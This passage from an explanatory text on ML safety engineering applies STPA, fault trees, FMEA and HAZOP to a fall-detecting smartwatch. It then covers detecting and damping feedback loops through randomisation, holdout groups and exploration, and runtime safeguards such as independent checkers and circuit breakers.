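| Responders act on an automated call | They have no contract to do so, or a storm cuts the phone network | Repeated false calls lead responders to treat the next one as less urgent |

False alarms make three of the six assumptions less likely to hold. A team that judges its detector mainly by how few falls it misses might overlook this effect and accept more false alarms.

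The team can check many of these assumptions before the product exists. It can ask an emergency service whether it would need a contract. It can also run a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person does the job of the unbuilt model. That person would monitor a volunteer on video and send alerts to the watch. The team could send false alarms at different rates to measure how many it takes before people stop wearing the watch.

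### Drawing the loops

The last column of the table lists single effects. To see whether they form a loop, the team can draw each influence as an arrow with a sign. A plus means that the two quantities rise and fall together, and a minus means that one falls when the other rises. The gardening problem then looks like this:

false alarms per hour worn → (−) hours worn in the garden → (+) training data from gardens → (−) false alarms per hour worn

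The loop is reinforcing because it has an even number of minus signs. Each minus sign reverses the direction of a change, so each pair cancels out.

The diagram also shows why a team could miss this problem after release. The total number of false alarms depends on how long people wear the watch, which adds another loop:

false alarms per week → (−) hours worn → (+) false alarms per week

This loop is balancing because it has only one minus sign. For example, someone might wear the watch while gardening for ten hours a week and get a false alarm every two hours, or five a week. If a worse model raises 0.8 false alarms an hour, but the gardener now wears the watch for only four of the ten hours, the weekly total falls to 3.2. A team that counts alarms per week would think the model had improved.

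Signs don't show how strong a loop is. Suppose a 10% rise in the false-alarm rate makes people wear the watch 5% less in the garden, and the lost data raises the rate by another 2% at the next retraining. Each round adds a fifth of the previous increase, so the total rise levels off at about 10 + 2 + 0.4 + … = 12.5%. If each round added more than the previous one, the rate would keep growing. A team has to measure or guess both the strengths and the delays.

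### STPA on the smartwatch

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more complete procedure that grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes its four steps. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, so it also covers accidents in which every component works but the components interact unsafely.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is harm to something that people value. For the watch, one loss is that a wearer dies or suffers worse injuries after a fall. Another is that someone else does, because an ambulance is busy with a false alarm. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The watch has at least two:

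- Unnoticed fall: a wearer lies injured and nobody who could help knows.
- Needless call-out: responders are on their way to a wearer who doesn't need them.

A broken gyroscope is not a hazard in this sense, because it is a possible cause inside one component, and neither is living alone, which is a fact about the wearer's surroundings. Engineers invert each hazard to get a constraint, such as "someone who can help must learn of an injured wearer within two minutes". They can add a further constraint for when the first is not met, for example that the phone must then alert a neighbour.

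**The control structure.** The team next lists who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Watch software | Calls responders | The model's output and "I'm fine" presses |
| Wearer | Wears and charges the watch, cancels calls | The watch's display and alerts |
| Responders | Send help | The call and the location |
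| Developers | Release a retrained model | Stored sensor readings and button presses |

Each controller also has a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during descent. The sensors register the vibration as touchdown, so the computer's process model changes to "on the ground". The computer then switches off the thrusters in mid-air, and the spacecraft crashes. At Warsaw, the A320's software made the opposite mistake and treated a plane on the ground as still in the air.

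Developers also have a process model. If gardeners leave the watch in a drawer, developers receive no false alarms from it and may think gardeners have no trouble with it.

**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The team considers each way for every action, including actions by people.

| | The watch calls responders | Developers release a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
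| Not given | No call after a fall that leaves the wearer unable to get up | No new model although the old one misses falls on carpet |
| Given wrongly | A call after the wearer swats a fly | A model that learned from "I'm fine" presses after real falls |
| Mistimed | A call that comes too late to save the wearer | A release before anyone has tested the model in ordinary homes |
| Wrong duration | A call that ends before the location gets through | A rollout that stops halfway, so some watches and phones can't communicate |

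Whether an action is unsafe depends on the situation. A 30-second wait before calling for help prevents needless call-outs, but it may be too long for a wearer who can't breathe.

**Loss scenarios.** The team then asks why each unsafe action might happen, and why a correct action might have no effect. An unnoticed fall could come about in at least four ways:

- The software accepts an "I'm fine" press as final, although the wearer doesn't move afterwards.
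- The model gives the software false feedback by missing a soft fall on a carpet.
- The software orders a call, but the phone is out of range.
- The call gets through, but responders go to the wrong building because the GPS position is inaccurate indoors.

Each scenario suggests a more specific design constraint. After the wearer presses "I'm fine", the software must check for normal movement and ask again if it finds none. The watch must warn the wearer when it loses its connection to the phone. The phone must send the wearer's home address along with the GPS position. Developers must not label a fall as a false alarm just because the wearer pressed "I'm fine". Before each release, they must also check the hours worn and the false alarms per hour for each activity, which would expose the gardening loop.

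New constraints create new control actions, so the team has to repeat the analysis. For example, a warning about a lost connection would sound whenever someone went into the garden without their phone, giving people another reason not to wear the watch.

### What do older methods find?

Engineers have used several other methods for much longer. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of Kästner's textbook, explains three of them with the example of a driverless train. Engineers can also apply them to the watch, starting with the hazard of an unnoticed fall.

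A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. Let F mean that the wearer falls and needs help, W that the watch isn't being worn, M that the model misses the fall, C that the wearer wrongly cancels the call, and P that the phone is out of range. Then

unnoticed fall = F ∧ (W ∨ M ∨ C ∨ P)

where ∨ means "or". A minimal cut set is a group of events that together cause the failure, with none to spare. This tree has four: F with W, F with M, F with C, and F with P. A designer tries to enlarge these sets so that more has to go wrong at once. If the watch had its own mobile connection, for example, an out-of-range phone would cause an unnoticed fall only if that connection failed too.

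Suppose that when someone falls, there is a 10% chance that the watch is in a drawer, a 2% chance that the model misses the fall, a 3% chance that the wearer cancels and a 5% chance that the phone is out of range. If these events are independent, the share of falls that go unnoticed is

1 − 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 19%

Halving the model's misses to 1% lowers this to 18%. But if the more sensitive model also raises more false alarms, and the chance that the watch is in a drawer rises to 15%, the result is 22%, so the better detector has made the product worse. The tree has no arrow from false alarms to W, so a team would notice this only if it already knew that the probability of W might change.

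The calculation also assumes that the model's mistakes are random, which *Planning for Mistakes* warns against. An obstacle detector could be right 99.99% of the time and still miss every wheelchair user. A fall detector that misses 2% of falls might miss every slow slide from a chair, which would make it useless to someone who always falls that way.

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works forwards from each component. A row in its table might list the model's failure to report a fall, the effect (an unnoticed fall), a possible cause (carpet), and a way to reduce the harm (a help button on the watch). Engineers usually score the severity of each failure to decide which to address first. Because FMEA doesn't start from a known accident, it can reveal unexpected ones. But a watch left in a drawer has no failed component, so engineers will overlook this problem unless they list the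 wearer as a component. They also examine failures one at a time, which makes combinations easy to miss.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late" to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. Applying "late" to the model's output suggests it might report a fall after the phone's battery has died. Applying "less" to the training data suggests the team may receive too little data from gardens. This nearly identifies the feedback loop, but it doesn't show why the data is missing or whether the shortage will get worse.

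In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer systems. Their prototype has two robot arms that support a patient during a breast X-ray, when staff can't because of the radiation. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions or a misreading of the system's state rather than from failed components. This suggests FMEA alone would have been a poor choice for the robot, though the analysis can't show whether the list of hazards was complete.

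STPA is a worst-case analysis and doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a team needs another way to decide which of the many scenarios to address first.

### Can a language model do the work?

Even a small system can require hundreds of scenarios. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a system with 20 control actions. If each action can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe action has four types of scenario, a team may have to write 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 scenarios. The total grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at 16 scenarios each, although they call the growth exponential. Writing 320 scenarios is a lot of work for a team that releases software every week.

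Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used the language model GPT-4o to list much of what could go wrong with a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with an interest in the product and 145 possible losses. The model then listed 1,159 hazards within minutes for less than $2 and, with human supervision, merged them into 50. One was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis.

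They also used the analysis to design new controls. Their original plan included a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, but the analysis showed that an operator might stop looking at it, so they added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alerts and a monthly check with the operator.

Hong and colleagues offer this as a position paper with one worked example, and they didn't test whether other developers would benefit. The low cost of the list is also less impressive than it seems, since people still have to judge its contents. For example, one of the 50 hazards is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state by Leveson and Thomas's definition. Hong and colleagues also found that the analysis soon became unmanageable without technical help, and they warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model.

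Raeisdanaei and colleagues evaluated a language model's suggestions for an aircraft's wheel brakes. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios as both correct and useful. In earlier studies that they cite, about half or less of the output was correct.

The score for scenarios is probably too high. The prompt included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios referred to them. The raters accepted all 22, including one about a satellite that couldn't collect scientific data, which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. Some of the 22 may apply to aircraft too, but if none counted, the score would fall to 27 out of 50, or 54%, close to the earlier results. The example also came from Leveson and Thomas's published handbook, so the model may have seen it in training.

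Neither score measures how many dangers the model missed. If a system has 200 important scenarios and a model suggests 50 of them, every suggestion is correct but three-quarters of the dangers are missing. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the model's list with a thorough one that it hadn't seen.

### Testing a controller that nobody can take apart

To use STPA, analysts must be able to describe what each controller does, which is difficult when a single neural network turns sensor readings directly into movements. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

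Their example was a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They couldn't divide the network into parts, so they divided the drone's mission into navigating, avoiding obstacles and landing. They then tested whether the drone could fly past a single tree in increasingly strong wind.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
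| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The drone succeeded in 90% of flights with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most failures to the drone dodging too weakly or too strongly, so they added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They don't report whether the retrained drone did better.

Even in still air, where every flight succeeded, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 25 centimetres. The success rate alone would not have revealed this. The team caught it because they had used STPA to define flying too close as a hazard before the test.

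The researchers nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to those it was originally trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. Their results don't support this, because the drone broke the distance rule even without wind. The tests were also small. If a drone succeeds in all 20 flights, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. All the flights took place in a simulator, which may not accurately represent real gusts, sensors or trees.

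### Simulating the feedback itself

The drone tests examine a fast control loop. A loop that runs through people's behaviour and retraining may take years, so engineers need a simulation in which the world changes in response to the system's decisions. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, built a tool of this kind to find unfairness that develops over time. It works in four steps:

1. The developer describes the system, a starting population and the ways in which decisions might change that population.
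2. The developer gives a range of values for each design choice and each uncertain fact about the world.
3. The tool simulates many combinations of these values, repeating each one because people's responses are partly random.
4. A statistical analysis estimates how much each choice or uncertain fact contributes to the differences in unfairness.

In a lending simulation, the gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants grew by at least 10 percentage points in about 17% of the 768 combinations tested. The bank's lending rule explained 77% of the differences. A rule that maximised profit led to less unfairness over time than a rule designed to treat creditworthy people in both groups equally.

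The likely reason is that loans can harm people who can't repay them. In some of the simulations, repaying a loan added 8 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removed 40. A group's average score then falls if fewer than five in six of its borrowers repay. A rule that lends more to a disadvantaged group can therefore lower that group's scores, and later its access to credit.

In a simulation of predictive policing, unequal allocation of patrols rose from 0.7% to 21.5% on average. The share of crimes that police discovered outside the predicted hotspots mattered most, explaining 69% of the differences, while the share discovered inside hotspots explained only 5%. But the researchers varied the share outside hotspots from 20% to 50% and the share inside only from 80% to 100%. Varying both over equally wide ranges would roughly double the contribution of the share inside hotspots,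 so the ranking depends partly on the ranges a developer chooses.

Testing every combination can take days. She and her colleagues instead tested a small set of combinations in which every pair of values appears at least once. With ten yes-or-no choices, 12 combinations can replace all 1,024. In the lending example, simulating 33 combinations took six minutes instead of 2.3 hours and gave nearly the same ranking of factors as simulating all 768.

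The tool partly answers the objection that a simulator contains the assumptions in doubt, because it allows for uncertainty about how strongly people respond. A developer who doesn't know how much a default lowers a credit score can try several values. But the tool can't vary an influence that nobody has included. If a simulation of the smartwatch assumes that everyone always wears it, it will never show what happens when someone leaves the watch in a drawer. She and her colleagues suggest using signed diagrams, like the one for the gardening loop, to build a better model of the surroundings.

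They didn't compare their simulations with real outcomes. That would require deploying many versions of a system, including unfair ones, which they consider ethically questionable. Instead, they point out that their results agree with earlier mathematical studies of lending and policing. This is weak support, because they took some of their assumptions about how people and places respond from those studies. The agreement suggests that the software works correctly, but it isn't independent evidence about banks or police.

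### Do these methods prevent accidents?

All of these methods depend on what the analysts can imagine. *Planning for Mistakes* says that fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP guarantee nothing, but that a structured search is better than unplanned brainstorming. Stefanakos and colleagues likewise say that SHARD's results depend on how creatively its users think. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier to see. A checklist can prompt a team to ask what happens if a call comes late, but the team also needs to talk to the people who will wear the watch to learn, for example, that they enjoy gardening.

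Examples from past accidents show little about what the original designers would have found, because someone who already knows about the accident will naturally choose the right question from hundreds of others. At Warsaw, for instance, asking what would happen if the reversers opened late would have led designers to the missing requirement that they work promptly after landing.

Evidence from before an accident is scarce. *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides promoting the hazard analysis method STPA, says controlled studies show that it finds more causes of accidents than older methods. Finding more causes prevents accidents only if they include the ones that matter and the team acts on them. Hong and colleagues note that outside traditional fields such as autonomous vehicles, most studies only discuss how hazard analysis might be used on machine learning. They also cite interviews in which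 developers were reluctant to adopt it without more time, incentives and support from managers.

Researchers could test the methods by asking analysts to list the hazards in products before release, then comparing the lists with later incidents. This comparison would still understate the benefit, because a team that fixes a hazard prevents the incident that would have confirmed the analysis, which can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

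## How can a loop be detected and kept stable in operation?

Reviewers miss some feedback loops before release, and other loops form only later, for example when another company starts using a model's output. Operators therefore need ways to detect a loop in a running system and to limit its harm before anyone understands it.

### Why a drift alarm doesn't reveal the cause

Operators usually monitor a deployed model with a drift detector, which compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when they differ. The alarm doesn't show what caused the difference. In the example of the website that forecasts attendance at a bar, the first forecast of 10 raised average attendance from 10 people to 15. A new bus route that brought five more people would have set off the same alarm.

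Retraining fixes the forecast if a bus route caused the change, but if the forecast itself caused it, a new forecast will cause another change. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) points out that in the second case developers may have to keep reacting to drift that their own updates introduce.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two popular detectors on simulated data in which predicting a kind of case made it more common. ADWIN, which here monitored the input data, detected all but the weakest loops when a simple model made the predictions, but it can't distinguish a loop from other changes in the data. DDM, which monitors the model's error rate, missed the loop in every test because the loop didn't make the model less accurate. A self-fulfilling prediction can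 lower the error rate, so a dashboard that shows only accuracy may show an improvement as the loop gets stronger.

As in the septic shock example, successful treatment can make a good model look inaccurate. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that clinicians can arrange follow-up appointments for those with high scores. In simulations, a monitor that ignored the effect of these appointments was the fastest to raise the alarm when the model deteriorated for all patients, partly because the appointments had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

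### Adding a little randomness

Randomly varying the forecast can separate the two causes because the variation is unrelated to anything else that affects attendance. Suppose the bar's forecast has settled at 20, with *e* = 0.5. Each afternoon the website publishes either 18 or 22, chosen by coin toss. Attendance averages 19 after the lower forecast and 21 after the higher one. Raising the forecast by four therefore adds two visitors on average, so *e* = 2/4 = 0.5. If a new bus route brought five more visitors a day, both averages would rise by five and the difference between them would stay the same.

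Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed this idea for large systems in which nobody knows all the routes by which a prediction might come back. They add a small random number to each prediction, record it, and later check whether the model's next prediction for the same item is related to it. If it is, the system contains a loop, because the random number could not have reached the next prediction in any other way. In the simplest version, the typical error in the estimated strength of the feedback is

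σ_natural / (σ_added · √n)

where σ_natural is the ordinary variation in the next predictions, σ_added is the size of the random numbers and *n* is the number of predictions. With a natural variation of 0.5, added noise of 0.1 and 10,000 predictions, the typical error is 0.05. That is enough to detect a feedback strength of 0.2 but not one of 0.05. Halving the noise would require four times as many predictions for the same precision.

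Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to about 100,000 records from a search engine's logs, and their method recovered the approximate shape of that feedback. This shows that the method can work on realistic data, but not that the search engine had a loop. The method assumes that a prediction affects only the next prediction for the same item, so it can't measure how promoting one news story takes clicks away from another.

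*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that adding more noise to published predictions measures feedback better but makes the predictions worse. It also notes that the noise can reveal "rogue" uses of a prediction elsewhere. This method is therefore one of the few that can expose a hidden loop that no one suspected.

Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a test that replaces some of the model's predictions. They divide cases into blocks by some feature, such as income, and give every case in a block the same label, regardless of what the model would have predicted. After a set number of cases, they swap the labels. If one kind of case becomes more common only while it receives a particular label, the labels are causing the change.

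On loan and water-quality data with an artificial loop, the test detected all but the weakest feedback almost every time. It failed on credit card data where only 0.172% of cases were in the rarer class. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without a loop, although the researchers had set the statistical test to allow 1%. Detection fell when an ordinary model handled as few as a quarter of the cases, because that model soon drove the loop to a steady state in which the data no longer changed. The test therefore works best soon after deployment, and a bank that used it would have to refuse some good applicants on purpose.

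### Keeping a group outside the model's influence

Operators can also withhold the model's output for a randomly chosen group of cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospital patients, 200 triggered an alert. Without treatment, 80 of them would have deteriorated, and treatment prevented 60 of those cases. Suppose the hospital hides the scores of 100 randomly chosen patients. About 20 of them would have triggered an alert, and eight of those 20 deteriorate. Developers can then retrain on the untreated risk of 40% instead of the 10% recorded among patients who were treated after an alert.

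This held-out group also helps identify the cause of drift. If the disease becomes more severe, more patients deteriorate in both groups, whereas a change only among patients whose scores doctors can see suggests that the model is the cause. The comparison is less clear if doctors learn from the scores they see and start treating the held-out patients differently too.

Withholding the scores does harm, because doctors who had them would have prevented about six of those eight cases. The estimate is also rough, since a rate based on 20 patients is typically off by about 11 percentage points. A larger group improves the model for everyone else but denies more people its benefit.

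Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate the best holdout size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that 10,271, or 2.6%, should be held out. A second method gave 13,313 but almost the same expected number of pre-eclampsia cases (8,164, compared with 8,172 for the first), so the exact size matters little. They advise choosing too large a group over too small a one, because the expected number of cases can rise faster below the best size than above it. By the paper's figures, the held-out women would have at most a few dozen more cases than if they had received scores. The researchers had to use synthetic data for part of the calculation, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not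 a recommendation for a real clinic.

Choosing who goes without is an ethical problem as well as a statistical one. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways of doing it:

- Choosing individuals at random gives representative data, but the hospital would not ask for their consent.
- Choosing whole hospitals or districts treats neighbours alike, but makes care depend on where people live.
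- Asking for volunteers respects consent, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the new model may be less accurate for everyone else.

Held-out patients get no score, but doctors can still offer them every treatment. Chislett and colleagues nevertheless think that consent may not justify withholding a score if doing so could cause more than minimal harm. They weigh that harm against the harm to later patients whose risk a badly retrained model would underestimate. A hospital that reliably recorded why doctors treated each patient might not have to choose between these harms, but Chislett and colleagues consider such records impractical in most of the UK.

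In policing, correcting patrol data requires occasional patrols in places the software would never choose, which may expose people on quiet streets to stops they would otherwise have avoided. Withholding patrols from a random set of busy streets could lead to more burglaries. Residents can't individually consent to or refuse either measure.

A hospital could also choose treatments partly at random, but this doesn't always reveal problems sooner. Feng and colleagues simulated it for follow-up appointments, with the odds still favouring the model's recommendation. Randomising sped up detection when the model's predictions went wrong for patients with an appointment but slowed it when they went wrong for patients without one, because most patients normally had no appointment and randomising gave more of them one. For this case, Feng and colleagues favour checking whether the predicted risks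 are too extreme in any group of patients. This check doesn't require randomising, but it does require a record of everything that influenced the clinicians' choices.

### Giving rare choices more weight

A system that makes some of its choices at random can also correct its own records. Suppose a website shows each of 1,000 visitors one item, choosing A with a probability of 90% and B with a probability of 10%. Item A is shown to 900 visitors and gets 90 clicks, and B is shown to 100 and gets 12. Inverse-propensity weighting, the same correction as the one for untreated patients, divides each click by the probability, or propensity, with which the system chose that item:

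A: 90 / 0.9 = 100

B: 12 / 0.1 = 120

These are the clicks we would expect if all 1,000 visitors had seen each item. B now ranks first, although A had more than seven times as many actual clicks.

The new ranking is the best estimate, but it is unreliable because B's figure comes from only 12 clicks. That figure has a typical error of about 32, compared with about 10 for A, so chance could easily explain a difference of 20. Reducing the error in the difference to 10 would take about 11,600 visitors at this split. An even split would take only about 3,900, but half of them would see the worse item.

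Here the website could have got the same answer by comparing clicks per display. Weighting becomes necessary when the system shows an item to some kinds of visitor more often than to others. Suppose half of the 1,000 visitors are regulars, who see B with a probability of 18%, and half are newcomers, who see it with a probability of 2%. B still has about 100 displays, 90 to regulars and 10 to newcomers. If ten of its clicks come from regulars and two from newcomers, the estimate is

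10 / 0.18 + 2 / 0.02 ≈ 56 + 100 = 156

This weighting correctly counts newcomers as half of the audience, but nearly two-thirds of the total now depends on two clicks. Developers often cap the weights to reduce the noise this causes, which introduces some bias. Weighting doesn't help if the system never shows an item or didn't record the probabilities when it made its choices.

### Exploration on a video platform

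Exploration means showing people items whose appeal the model is unsure about. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured its effects on one of the largest short-video platforms. In ordinary experiments, exploration often appears to reduce engagement or have no effect on it. These experiments also miss a possible benefit, because when one group of users discovers a good video, it soon reaches the comparison group too.

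Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group of users could see only its own share of the videos. One group's feed reserved places for new and little-watched videos. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group passed thresholds of positive responses ranging from 10,000 to 10 million. The researchers counted only responses that came after a video had stopped receiving extra exposure.

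The evidence that users benefit is less direct. In a separate four-week experiment, hiding a random part of the library reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and hiding more reduced it further. This suggests that a larger supply of good videos helps, though Su and colleagues warn that the benefit may level off. In a six-week test, they added randomness to the ranking in proportion to the model's uncertainty. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied users also rose. Exploration does little harm on such a platform because a viewer can skip a bad video in a second.

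*PIE* (2023) used four groups of users to distinguish the benefit to users of seeing unfamiliar content from what the recommender learns by showing it. Unfamiliar content increased strong connections between users and creators by 0.55% even when the recommender did not learn from the responses. Some of the benefit of exploration therefore does not come from correcting a feedback loop.

### Moving only part of the way

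Once operators know that a loop exists, they can damp it by moving only part of the way to each new fit. If the bar's website moves a fraction *a* of the way from its old forecast to the latest average, each retraining multiplies the error by

1 − a + a·e

With *a* = ½, this factor is the same as when only half of the customers react to each new forecast. For *e* = −1.2 it is −0.1, so the error almost disappears in one step, but for *e* = 1.2 it is 1.1, so the error still grows.

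| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = −1.2, full step | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| e = −1.2, half step | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| e = 1.2, full step | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
| e = 1.2, half step | 10 | 16 | 22.6 | 29.9 | 37.8 |

In the first row, a forecast of 10 keeps everyone away and a forecast of zero brings 10 people, so full retraining alternates between the two forever. Half steps end the alternation, but in the last row they only delay the rise, and the forecast passes 70 in the ninth month instead of the fifth. For any *e* below 1, a small enough step makes the forecast settle. If *e* is above 1, no positive step is small enough, and the website has to weaken the loop, for example by showing the forecast to fewer people.

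Retraining less often slows the oscillation but doesn't make it smaller. A website that makes a full update every second month still alternates between 10 and 0, only half as fast. Training on older data together with the latest month, by contrast, acts like taking a smaller step. Both approaches make forecasts slower to adjust when the world really changes. If forecasts had no effect and a bus route brought eight more people, half steps would leave the forecast four too low after the first retraining and two too low after the second.

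A model can also settle at the wrong value. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose cardiovascular risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score may settle at 30% because it prompts a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The score is then accurate, but it does not show how much the patient needs the full treatment.

A model can do harm on the way to a stable state. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adjusts the model in stages and keeps a chosen measure of risk under control at every stage. The paper proves that the method works under its assumptions and demonstrates it in numerical experiments on credit default.

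### Safeguards around the model

All of these methods take time, and a bad output may do damage within seconds. Software engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable components, as Kästner (2025) points out in *Machine Learning in Production*, and they can put similar safeguards around a learned model. The two booksellers whose programs drove a textbook's price into the millions could have used several kinds of safeguard:

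| Safeguard | What a bookseller's program could do |
|---|---|
| Input check | Ignore a rival's price that has doubled within a week |
| Independent checker | Block any price above ten times that of the cheapest used copy |
| Limit on action | Raise the price by at most 5% a day |
| Circuit breaker | Stop changing the price after ten rises in a row |
| Reduced operation | Go back to the last price that a person approved |
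| Safe state | Withdraw the book from sale |

**Input checks** reject data that is missing, out of date, outside its normal range or changing too fast. They miss errors that look normal, such as a smartwatch motion sensor stuck at the reading it gives when the watch is still. They can also miss a loop that shifts the data slowly. A check that rejects daily changes of more than 10% will accept a rise of 1% every day, which doubles the value in about 70 days. Also comparing each value with a fixed reference would catch this, but someone has to update the reference when real conditions change.

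**An independent checker** can override the model. In a doer-checker arrangement, a complex component proposes an action and a simpler one checks whether it is acceptable. For example, a learned model might choose a car's path while a few lines of ordinary code calculate whether the car can stop before the nearest obstacle. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 43 metres to stop. If the obstacle is closer, the checker brakes. Engineers can test this rule thoroughly even though they can't write a specification for the model.

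Like a second sensor, the checker helps much less if a single cause, such as a blinded camera, can make both it and the model fail. It must also be able to intervene. In Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking could not help because Uber's software had switched it off.

Operators may be tempted to disable a checker that can brake the car if it raises false alarms. A checker that makes ten decisions a second and wrongly brakes on one in 100,000 will stop the car about every three hours.

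**Limits on the size and speed of actions** work even when nobody knows what has gone wrong, but a limit on speed is a form of damping, so it only delays a runaway. With a cap of 5% a day, the booksellers' prices would have risen from $50 to about $216 in 30 days, instead of to about $62,000, but they would have kept rising. A fixed maximum would have stopped them, but it might have priced a truly rare book too low. Limits also fail when an emergency requires stronger action than they allow, as Uber's cap on braking did. A limit on each action may not be enough if the system can repeat the action, because many small movements in one direction add up to a large one.

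**A circuit breaker** stops a system's actions when some measure crosses a threshold. The five-second pause in futures trading during the flash crash worked because it gave buyers time to return. If the booksellers' programs had paused for a day and restarted with the same rules, the prices would have kept climbing. A pause helps only if someone repairs the loop or other forces push the system back in the meantime. A breaker can also miss the damage if it measures the wrong thing, such as software errors when the program is running perfectly.

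**Reduced operation** means continuing with fewer functions, at a lower speed or with more human help. The fallback must be able to handle the load, which Waymo's remote workers could not do when many cars sent requests for help at once. It must also be independent of the original problem. Developers often revert to the previous version of a model, but that version may have learned from the same distorted data. Reverting may also leave the newer model's effects in place, as returning to a chronological feed seems to have done on X.

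A **safe state** is a condition that the system can enter and remain in without causing harm. For a factory robot, this may mean cutting the power, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. A stopped insulin pump can't deliver an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes may become dangerously ill within hours if nothing replaces the insulin. Stopping the pump is therefore safe only if someone notices the alarm and responds in time.

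Whether a state is safe can also depend on the system's surroundings. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the Cruise car did so with a woman underneath it. Waymo's cars stood still in junctions that ambulances needed. A designer can provide several fallback states and a rule for choosing among them, but applying the rule requires information about the surroundings, and the car may be stopping because its sensors can no longer provide that information. A remote worker or a passenger could supply the missing information if the design lets them and they answer in time.
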